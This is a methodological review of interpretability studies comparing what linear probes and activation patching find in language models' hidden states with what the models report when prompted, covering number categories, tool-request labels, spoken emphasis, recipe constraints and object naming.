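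Phi and base Llama provide little evidence, because they also couldn't choose the larger of two numbers. Llama and Mistral made that choice almost perfectly but failed the one about the category, and this difference still needs an explanation. For now, the evidence supports the claim that these two models didn't report the category under three forced-choice wordings.

### "Classic" and "structural" categorical perception

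Cacioli classifies Gemma and Qwen as showing "classic" categorical perception, with a boundary in the hidden states and a matching switch in the answers. The other four models show "structural" categorical perception, with the boundary but no matching switch. On this view, the written form of the numbers stretches the geometry of the hidden states whether or not the model has explicit knowledge of the category.

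The name "classic" is stronger than the study's evidence supports. In people, the classic pattern also includes telling items apart better when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary, but Gemma and Qwen made too few mistakes for this difference to show up in their accuracy.

"Structural" is also a problem because it combines a result (the model didn't name the category) with an explanation (the input format created the boundary). The explanation applies just as well to Gemma and Qwen, whose tokenizers add a token at 10. It applies least well to Llama, which Cacioli puts in the structural group although its token count doesn't change. Cacioli also writes that models acquire the boundary from the statistics of digit strings during pretraining, which makes it a learned effect even if nobody taught the models the words for it. Testing a version of each model with random weights would help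 separate the two explanations. If the boundary came directly from the format, Mistral should show at least some of it before training, but Llama should not, because its starting vectors for 9 and 10 would be random and unrelated.

Cacioli also infers that the dissociation is "a property of the architecture, not the stimulus", because the same models fail at both 10 and 100. But Cacioli used the same kind of question at both boundaries, so a problem with the question would also produce failures at both. The models differ in training data, tokenizer, instruction tuning and size as well as architecture, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Cacioli tentatively suggests that Gemma and Qwen succeed because instruction tuning strengthened the boundary signal enough to affect their answers. If so, the difference comes from training. One could test this by tuning several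 copies of the same base model in different ways and asking each about digit count.

### An effect on comparisons

The boundary may influence the models' behavior even when they don't name it. When a model is asked which of two numbers is larger, Cacioli treats the size of the difference between the two options' logits as a measure of confidence. The study compared pairs on opposite sides of 10 with pairs on the same side, matching them for log-distance.

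In every model except Phi, confidence was higher for pairs that crossed the boundary. Llama's rose from 7.77 to 8.39 logits (8%), and Mistral's rose by 4%. In Gemma and Qwen, which name the category, the increases were only 2% and 1%. A simple explanation is that longer whole numbers are always larger, so length helps in comparing them. Llama and Mistral might then use a number's length without being able to name the category, which would be a more interesting dissociation than an unused pattern in the hidden states.

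The results don't fit Cacioli's account perfectly. If the boundary adds the same distance to every pair that crosses it, and distance produces confidence, the effect should appear in close pairs as well as distant ones. It should even be easiest to detect in close pairs such as 9 and 10, which differ so little in magnitude. But the difference was significant only at larger log-distances, from 0.30 to 0.60.

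The p-values are probably also too small. The design included 300 comparisons between numbers below the boundary, but the whole numbers from 1 to 9 form only 36 pairs. Unless the study used decimals, it must have repeated pairs. If a model computes its logits without randomness, each repeat gives the same result, so it raises the trial count without adding evidence.

### Changing Llama's hidden states

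To test whether the boundary plays a causal role, Cacioli used a form of activation patching on the instruction-tuned Llama. The "category direction" was the direction of the weights of a probe trained to separate numbers below 10 from the rest. Cacioli added a vector in this direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model compared numbers, and used ten random directions as a control.

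| Layer | Change in confidence | Change with random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 43.6 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 10.8 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34.3 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12.1 |

The table shows the size of each change but not its direction. At layer 5, the patch increased confidence by about 8% of its usual level, and at layer 8 it reduced confidence. Cacioli concludes that the category matters to the model's computation in early layers and hardly at all in the later ones, where the boundary is clearest. The text gives the effect at layer 5 as about 60 times larger than at layer 16, but the ratio calculated from the table is about 34. A ratio of 60 would match a comparison between layers 5 and 27.

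Part of this drop may come from the size of the patches. Cacioli set the size in proportion to the length of the probe's weight vector, which varies from layer to layer. A probe needs smaller weights when the hidden states are further apart. If the states at one layer were twice as large as at another but otherwise identical, the weights and therefore the patch would be about half as large, making the patch a quarter as large relative to the states. Hidden states tend to grow as successive layers add to them. The random patches, which were the same size as the real ones, also had less effect at later layers. The ratio of the real patches' effect to the random patches' effect falls only about 6.5-fold from layer 5 to layer 16, and it rises again at layer 23.

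It is also doubtful that the patches changed the category. The probe separated the numbers perfectly at every primary layer, but it had only 17 averaged vectors to fit in 4,096 dimensions, so it could have separated them perfectly with any labels. As a further check, Cacioli took the direction in which the vectors vary most and found that positions along it had an average correlation of 0.83 with the category. But ranking the numbers from 4 to 20 by size also gives a rank correlation of 0.83 with whether they have one digit or two, so this result is what one would expect if the direction represented only magnitude.

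A patch that changed the apparent size of a number would affect a model's confidence about which number is larger. In the Weber study, Cacioli patched a magnitude direction in Llama and also found a larger effect in an early layer than in a late one. This agreement is weaker evidence because the two experiments may have tested much the same direction. A better category direction would come from numbers close to the boundary, with magnitude held as constant as possible.

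Neither experiment measured whether patching changes the answer to a question about digit count. Gemma would be the natural model to test, because it already names the category correctly. If moving its hidden states for 9 across the boundary made it answer "two digits", the separation would be part of how it produces the name.

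## Comparing probe and answer on equal terms

Many studies of dissociation measure separation with a probe, then subtract the accuracy of the model's answers from the probe's accuracy to get the report gap. But the two accuracies come from very different tests. Choo and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompted models got definitions and four labelled examples. The extra examples make it much easier to learn how the researchers label doubtful cases, so they may account for some of the gap.

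Labels help a probe in two ways, and only one of them is unfair. The fair one is helping the probe find where a category lies among thousands of dimensions. The probe starts with no information about this and may need many examples to learn it. The model doesn't need this help, because training has already fitted its later layers to its earlier ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore compare the probe to a measuring instrument, and argue that training it on fewer labels would make it less precise without making the comparison fairer.

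But labels also show the probe what the researchers mean by the category. In Choo and colleagues' scheme, asking whether something is available counts as a simple lookup, while asking for the most recent winner counts as processing, because it requires putting several records in order. The model could use this information too, but four examples can't convey much of it.

### Two criteria from research on human learning

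Psychologists who study unconscious learning have a similar problem. In their experiments, people get better at a task by picking up a hidden pattern but can't describe the pattern afterwards. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed this research and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated learning without awareness. They proposed two criteria for such claims:

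- Information criterion: the test of awareness must ask for the same information that improved people's performance.
- Sensitivity criterion: the test of awareness must detect all the relevant knowledge that people are conscious of.

An experiment by McGeorge and Burton (1990) shows why the first criterion matters. People did arithmetic with four-digit numbers that each contained a 3. They then saw pairs of new numbers and had to say which one they had seen before. They chose the number with a 3 more often than chance but could say nothing relevant about the 3. Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, describes a later study that explained at least part of this result. People tended to reject numbers with repeated digits, which are less common in numbers with a 3. If the other digits are random, about 31% of numbers with exactly one 3 have a repeated digit, compared with 54% of numbers without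 a 3. People were therefore choosing partly by repetition, and the questions about the 3 did not ask about that.

For the second criterion, Perruchet compares two studies in which people responded to targets that appeared on a screen in a fixed sequence. In the first, people later failed to recognize the sequence. In the second, which used the same procedure but paid for each correct answer, participants recognized it very well. The task was tedious, and the people in the first study had probably not tried very hard.

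Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as similar as possible, so that only the instructions differ. They assume by default that people use the same conscious knowledge in both tests, and that one test detects more of it than the other. Researchers have to rule this out before claiming that some of the knowledge is unconscious.

In a language model, the probe replaces the performance test. The information criterion then requires the probe to rely on the category itself rather than on something that goes along with it, such as the topic or the identity of a word. The sensitivity criterion requires the prompt to give the model a good chance to report what it could. This criterion is hard to satisfy because prompting and probing remain different kinds of measurement, whatever the instructions. But a model can answer the same question in many wordings without getting tired or remembering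 its earlier answers, which is impossible with people.

The comparison with people is also limited because a probe can succeed with information that the model never uses, whereas people whose performance improves must be using what they learned. A report gap is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the human experiments would have been if they had met both criteria.

### What kind of help a request needs

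A model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, has to work out what kind of help a request calls for. Choo and colleagues divide this into three two-way properties:

- Source: is the information already available, or does it have to come from outside?
- Transformation: is a lookup enough, or does the information need processing, such as arithmetic or counting?
- World effect: does the request only ask for information, or does it change something?

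Together these make eight classes. For example, asking for a footballer's current club needs outside information but no processing, and it changes nothing. Asking an assistant to work out the tip on an $85 bill and add the total to an expense report needs processing and changes a record, but it needs no outside information.

The table below gives the results for all three labels together on the 920 test requests. The three baseline classifiers, which used only the text of the requests, reached 83.3%, 84.1% and 86.0%. The last column shows how far the best baseline beats the model's own answers.

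| Model | Probe | Answer | Report gap | Best text classifier minus answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 32.8 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 25.3 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% | 38.2 | 31.6 |

Replacing the probe with a text classifier that has no access to the model's hidden states would leave 65% to 83% of each report gap, so most of the gap isn't evidence that the model has information it doesn't report. The probes' advantage over the best text classifier is better evidence that the hidden states add something, but it is only 6.5 to 8.8 points.

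The results also vary widely across the three properties. The table shows Llama's accuracy on each one and its probe's accuracy on the separate set of deceptive requests, whose wording suggests the wrong label.

| Property | Probe | Answer | Gap | Probe, deceptive requests | Best text classifier, deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.3% | 78.8% | 18.5 | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Transformation | 97.3% | 88.8% | 8.5 | 67.1% | 55.7% |
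| World effect | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.2 | 97.3% | 79.5% |

Llama names the world effect almost perfectly, so there is no dissociation for that property. This is a little surprising, because the labelling rule for this property, which relies on the explicit verb, looks the most artificial of the three, but Llama evidently could apply it from the definition.

The gap comes mainly from the source property, whose labeling rules are also unusual. A request to play a named song counts as needing no outside information, even if playing it means contacting an external service. A request for a flight that meets certain conditions counts as needing it, because someone has to search for the flight. Facts that change over time count as outside information even if the model might remember them from training. Under these rules, a model could understand a request and still label it differently from the researchers.

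The four examples may have made this worse. Three were labelled as needing outside information, and the fourth was a request to set an alarm. None was a question the model could answer from general knowledge or from the request itself. The labels for the other two properties were evenly split. If Llama tended to give the more common label, it would make this kind of error on source. Counting how often it answered "outside" when the correct label was "available", and the reverse, would show whether it did.

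The deceptive requests weaken the case further. When the wording is misleading, the probe loses 25 to 30 points on source and transformation, the two properties with a noticeable gap. It still beats the text classifiers, but much of its accuracy on ordinary requests must depend on typical wording. The four models' probes get all three labels right on only 58–62% of the deceptive requests. Choo and colleagues don't report the models' prompted accuracy on these requests. The models' answers scored 54–69% on the ordinary requests, and if they did about as well on the deceptive ones, the gap between probe and answer would nearly vanish.

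Most of the labels come from language models. GPT-5-mini wrote 720 of the 920 test requests to fit specified classes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them. Those 720 came from a larger collection, and Gemini accepted 97.3% of that collection at the first review. More capable models can apparently apply the definitions fairly consistently, so the difficulty may be specific to models with seven to nine billion parameters or to this prompt.

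### What a table of matches and mismatches can show

The comparison of individual requests looks like stronger evidence. Only Llama's probe was right on 29.6% of requests, and only its answer was right on 3.6%. Choo and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a sign that the information is present in the model but doesn't reach the answer.

But the asymmetry follows from the overall accuracies. The difference between 29.6% and 3.6% is the report gap of 26.0 points. If the probe and the answer made their errors independently, we would expect only the probe to be right on 0.940 × 0.320 = 30.1% of requests and only the answer to be right on 0.060 × 0.680 = 4.1%. These are close to the observed figures, so whether the probe gets a request right is almost unrelated to whether the answer is right.

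Perruchet describes the same mistake in research on people. Some researchers looked only at items that people showed no sign of recognizing, found that people still responded faster to them, and inferred unconscious knowledge. This inference works only if both tests are perfectly reliable. Suppose the probe and the answer draw on the same information, but each independently fails on a random 20% of items. Only the probe will be right on 16% of items, and only the answer will be right on another 16%. Among the items that the model answered wrongly, the probe will still be right 80% of the time, even though it has no information that the answer lacks. Shanks and Perruchet (2002) built a model of human memory with only one source of knowledge and separate random errors in each test, and it reproduced a published dissociation fairly well.

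The share of items on which only the probe succeeds is therefore not an estimate of how often a model represents a category it can't name. Repeating the tests with a second wording would make the table more informative. If a model's errors are random and affect 20% of items under each wording, only 4% of items will get a wrong answer both times. If the errors come from a stable inability to name certain items, that share will stay close to 20%.

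### Emphasis in spoken sentences

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested how well language models can predict, from text alone, how strongly people emphasize each word when reading aloud. They used recordings of English audiobooks, for which a program had computed each word's emphasis from its pitch, loudness and duration. Each word was labeled non-prominent, prominent or very prominent. About 48% of the 90,063 words in the test set were non-prominent.

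A word's label depends a lot on the word itself, since readers rarely stress "the", for example. A lookup table that gives each word its most common label in the training data is right 62.0% of the time. The label also depends partly on the reader. Two people who read the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels, so the researchers estimate that no method could exceed about 80% from text alone. The best text model they trained reached 68.8%, so differences of a few points matter here.

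These are the main results for Qwen3.8 27B, an open model with about 27 billion parameters:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the starting vectors, which contain no context | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Prompt without examples | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 examples | 62.0% |

The probes in the first two rows had the same design and training data, so the labels can't explain why one did 3.8 points better. The improvement must come from information about the context that the model added to the word's starting vector.

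This control works because a linear probe sees the hidden state of one word at a time and can't work out the context itself. The researchers also tried a more powerful classifier that reads the whole sentence, which scored 67.8% on Qwen's hidden states, 66.5% on the starting vectors and 66.6% on random vectors that only identified each word. Someone who used only this classifier could have concluded that Qwen's hidden states add little.

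The prompt with 500 examples reduces the difference in the number of labelled words, but it still had only about 9,000, based on the average sentence length, while the probe's training set had two million. In BERT, an older and much smaller model, increasing the training data from 5,000 sentences to 116,263 raised the linear probe's accuracy only from 64.4% to 64.6%. More training data therefore probably makes little difference beyond 5,000 sentences, but a probe trained on just 500 might do noticeably worse.

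### Could Qwen have misunderstood the scale?

A model might rank the words correctly but put the boundaries between the labels in the wrong places. For example, suppose it gives "prominent" a probability of 0.60 for every emphasized word and 0.55 for every other word. It will label every word prominent, even though a cut-off at 0.575 would separate the two groups perfectly.

Recalibration corrects this kind of error. The researchers trained a small logistic regression on 500 sentences outside the test set to predict the correct label from the log-probabilities that Qwen gave to the three labels. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 62.0% to 62.3%, and training on as few as 50 sentences gave nearly the same result. Misplaced boundaries therefore explain very little of the gap.

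The question might also have been unclear. On a separate development set, the researchers asked which words a reader would say longest and loudest, which is closer to how the program computed the labels. With 500 examples, accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 63.5% for the original wording. They also showed the model every pair of words in a sentence, in both orders, and asked which was more emphasized. After they converted these comparisons into three levels, accuracy was 59.9%, also slightly below the original question.

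Formatting errors are an unlikely explanation too. The researchers counted whichever of the three labels had the highest probability as the model's answer, so they never had to interpret free text.

### How much of the context reaches the answer

With 500 examples, Qwen's answers are exactly as accurate as the lookup table's, but they could still contain information about context. Qwen's answer differs from the table's on 30.7% of words, and on these Qwen is right 39.5% of the time and the table 39.8%. The table is right much less often on these words than usual, so Qwen must have some ability to detect where the usual label is wrong, but it doesn't pick the correct replacement often enough to gain accuracy.

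The researchers measured this by comparing different occurrences of the same word. They used 948 words, making up 75% of the test set, that were prominent in some sentences but not in others. For each word, they calculated how often a method rates a prominent occurrence above a non-prominent one. A method that uses only the word's identity will score 0.5, because it gives every occurrence the same rating.

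| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Probe on the starting vectors | 0.52 |
| Prompt without examples | 0.53 |
| Position in the sentence only | 0.54 |
| Prompt with 500 examples | 0.63 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.69 |

The prompt with 500 examples covers about 63% of the distance between the two probes. The answers therefore contain much of the information about context that a linear probe can find, and the examples help the model report it. This partial gap in reporting is a much weaker result than finding that a model separates a category internally but answers at chance.

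### Which objections the emphasis study answers

The two studies have a similar basic design, but the one on emphasis tests more of the alternative explanations:

| Objection | Tool requirements | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt had too few examples | Four examples | Up to 500 examples |
| Labels alone explain the probe's accuracy | Classifiers that use only the text | The same probe on vectors without context |
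| The model put the boundary in the wrong place | Not tested | Recalibrated answers |
| The question was unclear | One prompt | Two other ways of asking |
| Accuracy hides a partial report | Not tested | Comparison within the same word |

The detailed comparison is limited to one model. In a second comparison, with a model that accepts audio, a probe reached 74.4% and the prompted model 39.2%, but the probe used the base version and the prompt used the instruction-tuned version. The prompted model was also less accurate than always answering "non-prominent", and when it could answer freely, it mostly repeated the words without labelling them. This shows that it couldn't do the task in that format, but provides little evidence about emphasis.

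The information criterion is harder to meet. The labels describe how one person read a sentence aloud, but the model may have reported how the sentence could sensibly be read. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis consider this mismatch the most likely explanation for the gap. A probe trained on thousands of recordings can learn audiobook readers' habits, such as lengthening the last word of a phrase. The gap is larger on the last word of a sentence (7.9 points) than inside it (4.2 points), although final words and words before punctuation together account for only 23% of it. Labels from listeners who mark the emphasized words would match the question better, since people also rely partly on their expectations when they judge emphasis.

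### When the answer beats the probe

In a study of recipes, the model's own words were a better guide than its hidden states. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients with substitutes, such as olive oil for butter. Another learned by reinforcement, and its reward was higher the more of the five ingredients a recipe left out. Neither version was given an explicit rule during training. Agarwal used 900 dishes for training and 100 others for testing.

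At first, the results look like a dissociation. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, the original model avoided all five for 4% of dishes, while the fine-tuned versions did so for about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the models to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use but they would avoid, the first fine-tuned version named an average of 0.16 of the five and the second named 0.07.

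This question probably didn't meet the sensitivity criterion. To answer it, a model has to write words such as "garlic" that it was trained not to write. Both fine-tuned versions also avoided these words when asked what a professional chef would use. The original model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes, but the fine-tuned versions did so for 36% and 14%. A yes-or-no question, such as "Would you put garlic in this dish?", would let a model report the constraint without writing the suppressed word.

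Agarwal also trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which of the five ingredients the model would leave out of a recipe. For comparison, Agarwal treated the model's own answer about what it would use as a prediction of the same recipes. Each method produced 500 predictions, five for each of the 100 test dishes.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting "left out" | 65.0% |
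| Always predicting each ingredient's more common outcome | 77.4% |
| Best probe | 83.8% |
| The model's own answer | 87.8% |

The report gap is −4.0 points, even though the probe learned from 900 labelled dishes. That is a difference of only 20 predictions out of 500, and Agarwal trained the probes once, so another run could give a smaller difference. Still, the result doesn't fit a general rule that probes reveal more than models' answers do.

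The probe may have done worse because it used a single hidden state from before the model started to write. Some decisions about a recipe may depend on earlier parts of the recipe, which did not exist at that point. The model's answer also has an advantage, because listing ingredients is more like writing the recipe than reporting a category.

This comparison may not concern the trained constraint. The probed model left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, so at most 19% could have left out all five ingredients. The fine-tuned versions left out all five in more than 90% of their recipes when Agarwal used the prompt format from training. Agarwal doesn't say which version the hidden states came from, but the probed model's recipes look more like the original model's.

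In that case, leaving out soy sauce usually just means the dish doesn't call for it. Nearly all of the probe's advantage over the simple prediction comes from soy sauce and sugar, where it gained 14 and 16 points. As Agarwal points out, the use of these ingredients varies a lot between dishes, so the probe may have detected the type of dish. The comparison would then be about how well the probe and the answer predict recipes, and the answer still does better.

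### A procedure for a fair comparison

The researcher should first fill the prompt with labelled examples, with equal numbers from every class. In the emphasis study, the 500-example prompt ran to 146,000 tokens, so several hundred short requests would be practical for any model that accepts long prompts. The researcher then trains one probe on exactly those examples and another on all the available labels. If the first probe still beats the model's answers, extra labels can't explain the gap. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because a probe may need more examples to find a category among thousands of dimensions.

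The next step is to recalibrate the answers on items outside the test set. For a two-way label, this only means choosing a new cut-off for the difference between the two options' logits. Choo and colleagues could do this for the source property with the 160 requests they used to choose layers. If Llama's accuracy rose from 78.8% to nearly 97%, its problem would be a misplaced cut-off. If accuracy barely moved, as in the emphasis study, the gap between probe and answer would be much more convincing.

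The baselines should use the same labels as the probe. Useful baselines include a classifier that sees only the text, the same probe on the model's starting vectors, and the most common label for each kind of item. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In the recipe study, the best probe is 18.8 points above the weaker of the two simple predictions but only 6.4 points above the stronger one. The researcher should give the probe's margin over the best baseline alongside the report gap, because a large gap means little if a text classifier would produce most of it.

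The results should include counts for all four combinations of right and wrong probe labels and answers, along with the counts expected if the errors were independent. To find stable failures, the researcher can ask each question in at least two wordings and train two probes on separate halves of the data. The best candidates for a dissociation are items that both probes label correctly and the model gets wrong every time. Some will still appear by chance, and the researcher can easily calculate the expected number from the error rates.

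Finally, the researcher should look just as hard for cases where the answer is more accurate than the probe. Testing twenty categories and publishing only the three with a large report gap is misleading, even if each comparison is fair. It helps to choose the categories in advance and publish every result. Where the answer is more accurate, probing the hidden states at later tokens can show whether the information appears only once the model has started to write.

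## Objects described but not named

Researchers defined most of the categories discussed so far, such as requests that need outside information, so a model can fail to name them because it misunderstands the definition. Naming ordinary objects mostly avoids this problem. If a model reads a description of an umbrella and can't produce the word "umbrella", the cause isn't an unfamiliar labelling rule.

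### The reverse-dictionary method

The reverse-dictionary task is to produce a word from its description. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used it to study hidden states in 15 open models. Each prompt contained up to 48 descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. Most of the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects.

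The researchers tested whether an object's category could be identified from the hidden state at the final arrow. They averaged the states for known members of each category, such as animals, and assigned each new object to the category with the nearest average. This was right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for an older set of word vectors. When the model had to repeat a given word instead of finding it from a description, accuracy fell to between 60% and 85%.

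In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 67 models. With 24 examples, Llama 3 70B named 89.5% of the objects, and its hidden states gave the right category for 90.6%. These averages don't establish a dissociation between naming and categorization, because the miscategorized objects could largely be the misnamed ones. Neither study looked separately at the objects the models failed to name. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

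### Sorting 200 nouns

In a study dated November 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit separated the failures from the successes. The study covers 200 concrete nouns and three small models, Qwen2-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters), SmolLM2-1.7B (1.7 billion) and Phi-3-mini, the largest. Each noun had a new description and a paraphrase, and 177 also had a dictionary definition. Cárdenas Piepereit chose the question and made the methodological decisions, and AI agents wrote the descriptions, ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

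The naming test gave a model three examples and then a description of an object, which the model had to name. The selection test gave the model the name and four descriptions: the right one, one of a similar object and two of objects from unrelated domains.

| Result | Qwen2 | SmolLM2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 30 | 148 | 138 |
| Not named, right description selected | 65 | 33 | 39 |
| Not named, wrong description selected | 27 | 5 | 6 |
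| Unclear | 78 | 14 | 17 |

The study bases its tip-of-the-tongue analogy only on the results in the second row. People with a word on the tip of their tongue feel that they know it and can often report part of it, such as its first letter, but the study did not test the model for either.

A model can also choose the right description in the selection test by guessing. If it recognizes only the kind of object, it can eliminate the two unrelated descriptions and guess between the other two, which would be right about half the time. The model may therefore never have fully identified some of the objects in the second row.

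### Comparing a description with a name

With 200 names and at most three descriptions of each, a probe would have very few examples to learn from. Cárdenas Piepereit instead compared pairs of hidden states from the same model. The first is the state at the last word of a prompt that contains the description and ends "This object is called". The second comes from the same closing phrase followed by the name, without the description. If the first state contains information about the name, it should be closer to the second than to the corresponding states for other names.

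The true name competed with ten others that were about as familiar to the model and, in nearly all cases, had the same number of tokens. Some vectors are close to almost everything and would win too often, so the study used a corrected similarity:

similarity = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r is a vector's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours among the states it is compared with. The result is the reciprocal rank of the true name, which is 1 if that name comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Ordering the 11 names at random would give an average of 0.27.

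For the new descriptions, the average at the best layer was 0.76 for Qwen2, 0.90 for SmolLM2 and 0.91 for Phi-3. With shuffled labels, the best layer stayed below 0.33 in 95% of trials, so picking the best of many layers doesn't explain these averages.

However, the ten competing names weren't chosen for similar meanings. Suppose the 200 objects fell into ten equal groups, such as tools and animals, and only the right group could be identified from a hidden state. On average, about one of the ten competitors would come from that group, so the true name would still get an average reciprocal rank of about 0.80. Much of the high score could therefore come from identifying the kind of object.

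### Patchscopes

The study also used a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, one of several that use a model to put its own hidden states into words. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save a hidden state from one layer.
2. Start a second prompt that encourages repetition, such as "tree → tree; seven → seven; ?".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state of the question mark with the saved one.
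4. Let the remaining layers run and read the model's prediction.

The second prompt doesn't mention the object, so any information about it has to come through the inserted state. The remaining layers can still add facts from the model's training, so a correct answer doesn't show that the state contained all the information in the answer.

Different second prompts can extract different information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed how Vicuna 13B processes "Diana, Princess of Wales" by using a second prompt that asks for a description. Given states from the first two layers, the model produced "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits only "Wales". By the sixth layer, it described Diana herself.

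In the naming study, Patchscopes barely worked. Cárdenas Piepereit ranked the first token of the true name against those of the ten other names, and the best reciprocal ranks were between 0.29 and 0.35. Either the hidden states don't contain the name in a form that this prompt can extract, or such small models can't follow the prompt. One could test the second explanation by inserting a state from the name itself. If the model couldn't repeat the name even then, its failure with descriptions would be little evidence that their hidden states lack the name.

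There is some evidence that names can be recovered from single hidden states. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) reconstructed up to 65% of the names of people, places and organizations exactly. But the original text contained the name, and the researchers trained a vector to prompt the reconstruction. The same approach recovered only 9% of random three-token sequences, so it doesn't work on just any recent text.

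Disagreement between methods is not unusual. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared ways of estimating which language a multilingual model works in internally. Decoding words from the hidden states indicated English more often than analyzing the states' positions did. A similarity score can likewise detect information that a decoding method misses.

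### Moving the description into another prompt

Activation patching can test whether a hidden state affects the name the model produces. Cárdenas Piepereit used prompts that ended with "This object is called" but didn't describe any particular object. One version replaced only the hidden state at "called". The other replaced the hidden states across a whole dummy description, which repeated the word "thing", with those from a real description.

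The table shows how much more the object's own description raised the log-probability of its name than another description did. An advantage of 0.7 doubles the probability, and 2.3 multiplies it by ten. The percentages give the layer's depth in the network.

| Model | Other description | All positions, 50% | All positions, 75% | One position, 50% | One position, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Unrelated objects | 7.54 | 1.99 | 0.11 | 4.58 |
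| Qwen2 | Similar object | 1.34 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2 | Unrelated objects | 13.82 | 3.93 | 0.06 | 5.73 |
| SmolLM2 | Similar object | 3.05 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3 | Unrelated objects | 16.61 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 13.11 |
| Phi-3 | Similar object | 3.86 | 0.03 | −0.20 | 4.28 |

Patching all positions at half depth has a large effect, but it is close to inserting the description itself. The later layers can then process the description much as they would in an ordinary prompt, so it would be surprising if it didn't have more effect than an unrelated one. Patching a single position at that depth does almost nothing. At three quarters depth, patching the single position has a much larger effect, and the description's own positions matter less.

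The most likely explanation is that attention moves the information from the description to the end of the prompt between these depths. If so, the single-position result at half depth may be weak only because the information is still at the earlier tokens.

The study's internal preregistration required patching and at least one of the other two measures to succeed at nearby layers. All three models passed with all three kinds of description because the similarity measure, rather than Patchscopes, met the second condition. But in the middle layers, the rule used the version of patching that covers all positions, so passing is stronger evidence that the description can lead to the name than that a single hidden state contains it.

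### Named and unnamed objects

Cárdenas Piepereit originally planned to compare naming failures where the model selected the right description with failures where it didn't. But SmolLM2 had only 5 failures of the second kind and Phi-3 had only 6, which was too few. Cárdenas Piepereit instead paired failures of the first kind with objects that the model both named and matched to their descriptions. The pairs were similar in familiarity, word frequency and length, among other things.

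Patching all positions helped the unnamed objects less than the named ones. Their advantage over unrelated descriptions was smaller by 1.5 to 2.5 log units, depending on the model, but the similarity measure did not differ significantly. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name is reduced but not absent when naming fails. Some reduction was likely because an object counted as named only if the model also ranked its name among the top five.

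The study also tested whether the models processed the descriptions of unnamed objects less consistently. For each object, it averaged the hidden states over the description's tokens and ranked the 200 paraphrases by their similarity to that average. A high reciprocal rank means the model represents two differently worded descriptions of the same object similarly. The differences below are in standard deviations, adjusted for remaining differences between the paired objects.

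| Model | Pairs | Unnamed | Named | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 15 | 0.797 | 0.749 | −0.33 | −3.67 to 2.90 |
| SmolLM2 | 30 | 0.777 | 0.933 | −0.63 | −1.40 to 0.14 |
| Phi-3 | 34 | 0.867 | 0.833 | +0.27 | −0.29 to 0.75 |

Phi-3 passed a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one group is worse than the other by less than a chosen margin, here 0.30 standard deviations. Passing doesn't show that the groups are equal. SmolLM2 had a statistically significant deficit in the planned test (p = 0.036 after correction), but the interval for the deficit includes zero. Removing two name-associated directions from the hidden states also weakened the result to p = 0.07. The models' starting vectors already showed a nonsignificant difference of −0.38, so the wording of the descriptions may explain part of the deficit.

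With 30 or 34 pairs, the intervals extend roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations in each direction, which is narrow enough to detect a large difference but not a moderate one. The adjustment also estimates six parameters from the same few pairs. The intervals for SmolLM2 and Phi-3 overlap, so the two models may not differ. Cárdenas Piepereit conjectures that larger models might keep an object and its name more separate.

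Halving the intervals would take about four times as many pairs. At the same failure rates, the 1,854 objects in THINGS would provide roughly 300 to 360 failures for each of these two models.

### Knowing the kind of object but not its name

The patching results suggest that the hidden states contain more information about the kind of object than about the exact object. At three quarters depth, patching one position with the object's own description gives Qwen2 an advantage of 4.58 over unrelated descriptions but only 0.70 over a similar object's description. The similar description therefore provides about 85% of the benefit in Qwen2, compared with 86% in SmolLM2 and 67% in Phi-3.

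Patching all positions in Phi-3 at the same depth gives the object's own description an advantage of only 0.03 over the similar one, which Cárdenas Piepereit treats as a possible sign that only the category remains. But patching a single position at that depth gives an advantage of 4.28, so the specific information is still present at the end of the prompt. Both results are averages over all 200 objects, not just the unnamed ones.

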